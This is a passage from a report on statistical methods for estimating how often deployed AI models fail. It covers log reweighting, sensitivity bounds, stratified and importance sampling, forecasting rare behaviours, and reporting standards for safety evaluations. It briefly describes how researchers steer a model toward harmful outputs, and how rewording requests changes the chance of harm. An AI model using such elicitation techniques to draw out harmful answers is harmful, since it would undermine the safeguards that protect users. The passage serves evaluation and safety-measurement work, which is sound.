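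Other teams protect themselves against bad weights by adding a second model that predicts the outcome. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimate the average rating that a target population would give as

(average of m over the target) + (average of w × (Y − m) over the source)

where the source is the rated sample, Y is a person's rating, m is the predicted rating and w is the weight, which also allows for ratings that people failed to complete. The second term uses the observed ratings to correct mistakes in the predictions. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough, because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. If every weight were 20% too low and every prediction 10% too high, the result would be off by only 2%.

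In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, the combined method had less bias than competing methods, and its intervals remained reliable under stronger sampling bias. The researchers introduced the sampling bias themselves, so they knew the right answer. They also assumed the second condition, that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. Combining two models does not help if both are trained on a log in which that condition fails.

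A more realistic test had a mixed result. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, used early Chatbot Arena votes and AI judges' labels from a middle period to estimate how well a scoring model would predict people's later votes. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The corrected estimate was 0.848, 0.051 above the uncorrected one. The AUC observed on the later votes, which had been held back, was 0.810.

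The uncorrected estimate of about 0.797 was closer to the revealed figure than the corrected one. Shi and colleagues caution that the estimates and the revealed figure measure slightly different things, so the comparison does not cleanly measure bias. It also provides no evidence that the correction improved the estimate.

The other test used census records and AI predictions of who earned more than $50,000. The correction raised the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, against a revealed figure of 0.855, reducing the error by 92%. The researchers had deliberately selected people by age, and age was in the data. A developer's log is more like the Chatbot Arena test, because nobody knows everything that determined who is in the log.

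### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the developer cannot check how often the model fails in missing conversations, it can calculate how much the answer depends on that rate. In the two-group example, the logged conversations contribute 3.6 failures per 100,000 to the overall rate and the missing ones make up 10% of use. If the model fails U times per 100,000 in the missing conversations, the true rate is

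T = 3.6 + 0.1U

With no assumption about U, the true rate could be anything from 3.6 to about 10,000 per 100,000. A sensitivity analysis narrows that range with an explicit assumption, for instance that the unlogged rate for B is within some factor of the logged rate of 20.

| Largest assumed factor | Unlogged rate for B | True overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary poststratification) | 20 | 5.6 |
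| 2 | 10 to 40 | 4.6 to 7.6 |
| 3 | 6.7 to 60 | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| 10 | 2 to 200 | 3.8 to 23.6 |

These ranges don't include sampling noise. For a factor of 2, the range is 4.6 to 7.6. With a million graded responses, adding 95% margins to each end would widen it to about 3.1 to 10.2. Grading more responses would bring it closer to 4.6 to 7.6 but could not make it narrower than that.

The calculation can also start from a release limit and find the unlogged rate that would reach it. If the developer would delay a release at 7 failures per 100,000, the unlogged rate would have to reach 34, or 1.7 times the logged rate, to change the decision. People who share their data and people who don't could quite plausibly differ by that much, so the poststratified figure of 5.6 would be weak grounds for releasing the model. If the limit were 50, the unlogged rate would have to reach 464, more than 23 times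 the logged rate, and the developer could be much more confident in releasing it.

Bounds can be far too cautious. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used a language model to help predict the results of experiments on news headlines, and calculated a bound on the error from poor overlap between populations. The actual error was much smaller, which the researchers could see because they had the real results of the experiments. A developer that has never graded an unlogged conversation cannot tell whether its bound is too wide, and it has only indirect evidence for choosing the factor. One guide is how much failure rates differ between groups it can observe. In the example, A and B differ by a factor of 10, so a limit of 2 for unobserved people is hard to defend.

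## How stratified sampling and added sources fill the gaps

Reweighting changes how much each graded response counts. A developer can also change which responses it grades, either by drawing more conversations from groups that would be rare in a random sample or by collecting conversations from people who don't appear in the log.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the log into strata before grading anything, then draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. The overall failure rate is the average of the strata's rates, weighted by their real sizes, as in poststratification. Choosing the sample sizes in advance prevents an important stratum from ending up with only a handful of responses by chance.

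The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out which sample sizes give the most precise overall rate for a fixed amount of grading. If stratum j makes up a share Pⱼ of the target and has a failure rate rⱼ, its share of the sample should be proportional to

Pⱼ × √(rⱼ(1 − rⱼ))

The square root is the standard deviation of a result that is either a failure or not. When failures are rare, it is very close to √rⱼ, so a stratum with four times the failure rate of another should get twice as many responses relative to its size.

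In the earlier two-group example, A accounts for 80% of use and B for 20% (but only 11% of the log). A fails 2 times per 100,000 and B fails 20 times. Neyman's formula gives 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 for A and 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89 for B, so B should get 0.89 / (1.13 + 0.89), or about 44% of the sample.

| How the evaluator divides a million graded responses | B's share of the sample | Standard error of the overall rate, per 100,000 |
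|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the log | 11% | 0.93 |
| In proportion to real use | 20% | 0.75 |
| Neyman allocation | 44% | 0.64 |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by about half compared with a random sample of the log. Grading 475,000 responses would then give as precise an estimate as grading a million randomly sampled ones.

The formula needs failure rates that nobody knows before the test, but the previous model's rates are usually good enough. If the evaluator gave B anywhere from 30% to 60% of the sample, the variance would be at most about a tenth higher than with the ideal 44%. Software can sort the log into strata by language or topic. Sorting mistakes reduce precision but don't bias the estimate for the log, because every conversation still has a known chance of selection.

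This extra precision applies only to people who are already in the log. If the model fails 40 times per 100,000 in B's unlogged conversations, the true overall rate is 7.6, but the estimate still centres on 5.6. Neyman allocation reduces the typical total error only from 2.2 to 2.1. The usual 95% interval narrows from 3.8–7.4 to 4.3–6.9, so its upper end falls further below the true rate.

Neyman allocation can also sample too few responses from a small group that the model serves badly, because it is designed to estimate the overall rate. Suppose a group receives 0.1% of responses, and the model fails on 300 per 100,000 responses to that group and 2 per 100,000 to everyone else. The formula gives the group only 1.2% of the sample, so 200,000 graded responses would include about 2,400 for the group, with about seven failures among them. To compare two models for this group, a developer could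 reserve 10,000 responses for it, enough for about 30 failures, with very little loss of precision in the overall rate.

### Failures too rare to appear

An evaluator who grades n responses and finds no failures can put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A sample of 200,000 responses with no failures rules out only rates above 1.5 per 100,000. If one stratum has 2,000 of those responses, the limit for that stratum is 150 per 100,000.

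Williams and colleagues needed a more demanding calculation for their prediction about new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4, because their audit might miss a behaviour that occurred fewer than ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases of a behaviour drops to 0.5% when the expected number is 20. With about 700,000 responses, the threshold rate is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

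That is nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three, mostly because the audit needs ten cases instead of one. If a product writes a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times a day.

OpenAI expected its replays to measure failure rates as low as one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. OpenAI also gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. For such rare failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people or software try to make the model fail.

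### Sampling likely failures more often

Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct for the resulting bias. Suppose a model fails once per 100,000 responses, and a quick classifier flags one prefix in 1,000 as risky. Suppose also that the flagged prefixes account for 80% of the failures. A random sample of 200,000 responses would contain two failures on average, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be 71% of the true rate.

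Neyman's formula would give the flagged prefixes about 6% of the sample, or 12,000 responses, which would contain about 95 failures. To correct for the oversampling, each of these responses would get about a sixtieth of the weight it would have in a random sample. The standard error would fall to 34% of the true rate.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the classifier misses. The other 188,000 responses would probably contain none, but the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 1.6 failures per 100,000, which is higher than the true rate for the whole log. An evaluator who graded only the flagged prefixes would not see this uncertainty.

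A prompt may also draw a harmful answer only occasionally, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

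Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by

(probability that the real model would write it) / (probability that the unsafe version would write it)

Suppose the real model would give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in five. In 500 tries, the unsafe version would give about 100 harmful answers. If each had a weight of 0.0005, the estimate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. The real model would probably give no harmful answers in 500 tries.

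This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It works only if the unsafe version can write every harmful answer that the real model might, because otherwise the sample would miss some failures. Angell and colleagues deal with this by blending the unsafe version with the real model. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial models don't.

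Their most important finding for coverage is that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for a logged prompt may therefore poorly predict what happens when someone outside the log words the same request differently.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test instead of reweighting. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the failure, then fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts to estimate how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. They extend this curve to the much larger number of prompts expected after release.

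In a hypothetical example, the riskiest prompt in 100 causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then cause a failure about 2% of the time.

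Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some errors must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts.

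The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. It can therefore estimate what a hundred times as much of the same traffic would produce, but new kinds of customers could make the forecast too high or too low. Similarly, Williams and colleagues warn that oversampling risky prefixes would not be enough if a new model's abilities created dangers that old conversations rarely bring out.

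### Recruiting people and collecting their chats

An evaluator can write to randomly chosen addresses and pay people to use the new model for a few weeks. This gives people who have never used a chatbot a chance of selection. Lending out devices, as Ipsos did for its survey panel, extends that chance to people without internet access. However, people still choose whether to take part. Participants also know that somebody will read their messages, so few are likely to mention a crime or a plan for suicide. Some may invent questions to earn their fee.

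Panels are also small. If 2,000 people each sent 50 messages, the evaluator would have 100,000 responses, but one person's messages tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same person, the effective sample size would be 100,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 29,000. Even if the model never failed in this sample, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 10 per 100,000 by the rule of three.

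Donated chat histories, such as those from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, can be more natural because people may have written them before they knew a researcher would read them. But donors select themselves too, and people who distrust researchers are unlikely to donate.

Donation could still reach some people who refuse to share data with an AI company but would share it with a university. Researchers could ask donors whether they had turned off data sharing, replay both groups' conversations through the new model, and compare the failure rates. The developer's own log can't provide this comparison. Researchers would need about 8,000 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 responses. They would need more to account for the similarity between messages from the same donor. For a failure that occurs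 5 times per 100,000, they would need about 470,000 responses from each group, so the comparison is realistic only for common failures.

Survey researchers often combine several sampling frames, such as lists of landline and mobile numbers. Someone on both lists has two chances of selection, so researchers have to adjust for the overlap. A developer can avoid this overlap by using donated conversations only for people missing from its log.

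In the two-group example, the unlogged half of B accounts for 10% of use. Suppose the developer obtained 20,000 responses to donated prompts from these people and found that the model failed 40 times per 100,000. The estimate would centre on the true rate of 7.6. The typical total error would fall from 2.1 with the log alone to 1.5, but no further, because the donated sample would contain only about eight failures. With 100,000 donated responses, the error would be 0.8, whereas no amount of extra data from the log could bring it below 2.0. Some of the bias will remain if the donors aren't typical of B's other unlogged users.

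### Simulated users and expert-written cases

When nobody from a group will share conversations, someone has to write them. Experts know about situations that rarely appear in logs. A nurse, for example, might know how patients describe an overdose they are trying to hide. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) combine prompts from places where people ask real questions, prompts written by experts, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps. They label every prompt by subject, type of task and cognitive complexity to see which combinations are missing.

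They also aim to keep 65% of the test set fixed between rounds, to allow fair comparisons over time, and to refresh the rest so that it can follow changes in what people ask. Their validation results measure how well automated judges agree with experts, not whether the prompts resemble users' own.

Expert-written cases overrepresent what experts remember. Clinicians mostly meet people who have sought care, so a test they write may leave out people who avoid doctors and ask a chatbot instead. Experts also have no natural way to decide how many cases of each kind to write, so the failure rate across their cases can't be used as the failure rate in real use unless somebody separately estimates how common each kind is.

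Simulated users, such as those Transluce wrote to test how models respond to people in crisis, depend on whoever writes their instructions and on the model playing them. That model may write more clearly or accept advice more readily than a real person in distress.

There is little direct evidence that simulated users behave like real ones. Even if they write like real people, as Transluce intended, they may react differently to what the model says. Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating several turns, perhaps because the simulated turns were unrealistic or because later turns matter little for most of the failures they measured. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks evaluators to explain how these users may differ from real people and to check them against real use where possible.

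A developer could make that check on groups its log covers well. For example, it could simulate students asking about exam stress and compare the model's failure rates with simulated and real students. If the rates matched for several such groups, the developer would have more reason to trust the simulation for a similar group outside the log. The match would be much weaker evidence about people unlike anyone the developer has observed.

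### Staged release

A developer can also release a model to a small part of the public and measure the results before releasing it more widely. If it picks existing customers at random, the results should represent current customers well but will add nobody new. Releasing the model first in a new country, or to hospitals that have never used it, reaches new people, though the first to sign up there will also be early adopters. This still leaves out people who refuse data sharing, because the developer is not allowed to grade their conversations after release either.

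Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly correct for differences between test prompts and real ones, but does not account for changes over time. For instance, a three-week trial in a school might end before students discover that the model can do their coursework.

A staged release exposes real people to failures, so it is a reasonable way to measure false claims about tools but a poor way to find out whether a model helps people hurt themselves. To show that a failure occurs less than once per 100,000 responses, the developer needs 300,000 responses without one. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the first failure would come after about 10,000 responses on average, and the developer could stop the release then if it noticed the failure.

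### Groups that nobody has labelled

Stratified sampling requires the evaluator to name the groups in advance, but a model may fail badly on a group nobody thought of. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*, estimate the highest average error in any group above a chosen size, without needing a list of groups.

Li and colleagues predict the error from recorded characteristics, then average the predictions over the worst-predicted share of the population. For a chatbot, the characteristics could be the language, topic and length of a conversation. Simply selecting the worst results would not work. If a model failed 5 times per 100,000 responses, all the failures could be put into a group containing 1% of responses, which would then have a failure rate of 500 per 100,000. That group would be defined by chance failures rather than by any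 shared characteristic.

The table gives invented predictions for four kinds of conversation.

| Kind of conversation | Share of log | Predicted failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | 60% | 1 |
| Factual questions | 30% | 4 |
| Personal advice | 8% | 15 |
| Long late-night talks about health | 2% | 60 |

The average failure rate is 4.2 per 100,000. The 5% of the log with the highest failure rate consists of all the late-night talks and part of the personal advice, so its rate is (2% × 60 + 3% × 15) / 5% = 33 per 100,000. If the predictions are right, no group defined by these characteristics that makes up at least 5% of the log can have a higher rate.

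The calculation can also start from the highest failure rate the developer will accept. If that limit is 20 failures per 100,000 in any group, the table guarantees it only for groups that make up at least 12.5% of the log. Many groups that a developer would want to protect are much smaller.

Rare failures make the predictions hard to estimate. At an average of 4.2 failures per 100,000 responses, a sample of 200,000 would contain about eight, far too few to learn which characteristics matter. The method works better for common failures, or for grades that measure how bad each response was. It also can't distinguish people whose recorded characteristics look the same, such as a man in a manic episode and an ordinary founder who both ask for a business plan. Because people missing from the log aren't a subgroup of it, the worst-case figure covers them only if their conversations resemble some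 mix of the logged ones and fail at the same rates.

### What an evaluation report should state

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The paper describes the basic question as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" A developer can answer that question correctly for every input and still get the overall failure rate wrong, because the rate also depends on which inputs the developer chose.

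Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, has more detailed advice on that choice. Under this guidance, evaluators should test the product they are making claims about, so they should not use an API test to support a claim about a consumer chatbot. Tests should vary by region and language, and include images, audio or documents if the harm arises through them. They should also include cases of different severity and allow results to be reported for each level.

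Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and 100 for complex conversations. These numbers are enough to compare models that fail often, but by the rule of three, 1,000 items with no failures are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. If the evaluator divided the 1,000 items equally among ten languages, the limit for each language would be 3%.

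Reporting standards are also developing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers disclose evaluations in model reports, starting with chemical and biological risks. It aims to show the public what each evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that work on AI measurement, similarly recommends sharing enough information for readers to understand the results and use them responsibly.

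OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. These methods draw on different conversations, so a reader needs to know which population each figure describes. The table lists the further details a report should give for an evaluation based on customer traffic, and what Williams and colleagues gave for the GPT-5.4 forecast.

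| Item | What the report should state | The GPT-5.4 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whose use, in which product and period | ChatGPT use from 7 to 21 days after release |
| Frame | The log, and who could appear in it | GPT-5.2 conversations from users who shared their data |
| Exclusions | Each filter, and the share of use it removes | The filters, without the shares |
| Dates | When the developer collected the prompts and measured the outcome | December 11 to January 31, and March 12 to 26 |
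| Unit | Responses, conversations or people | Responses |
| Weights | How the evaluator calculated them, and the effective sample size | Equal weights for all sampled messages |
| Rates by stratum | The rate and number of failures in each group | Rates for each kind of misbehaviour, over all users together |

Interpreting the forecast requires knowing how much use the filters removed. If they removed 5%, the true failure rate would be double the reported rate only if the model failed 21 times as often in the removed use as in the log. If they removed 30%, failing 4.3 times as often would be enough.
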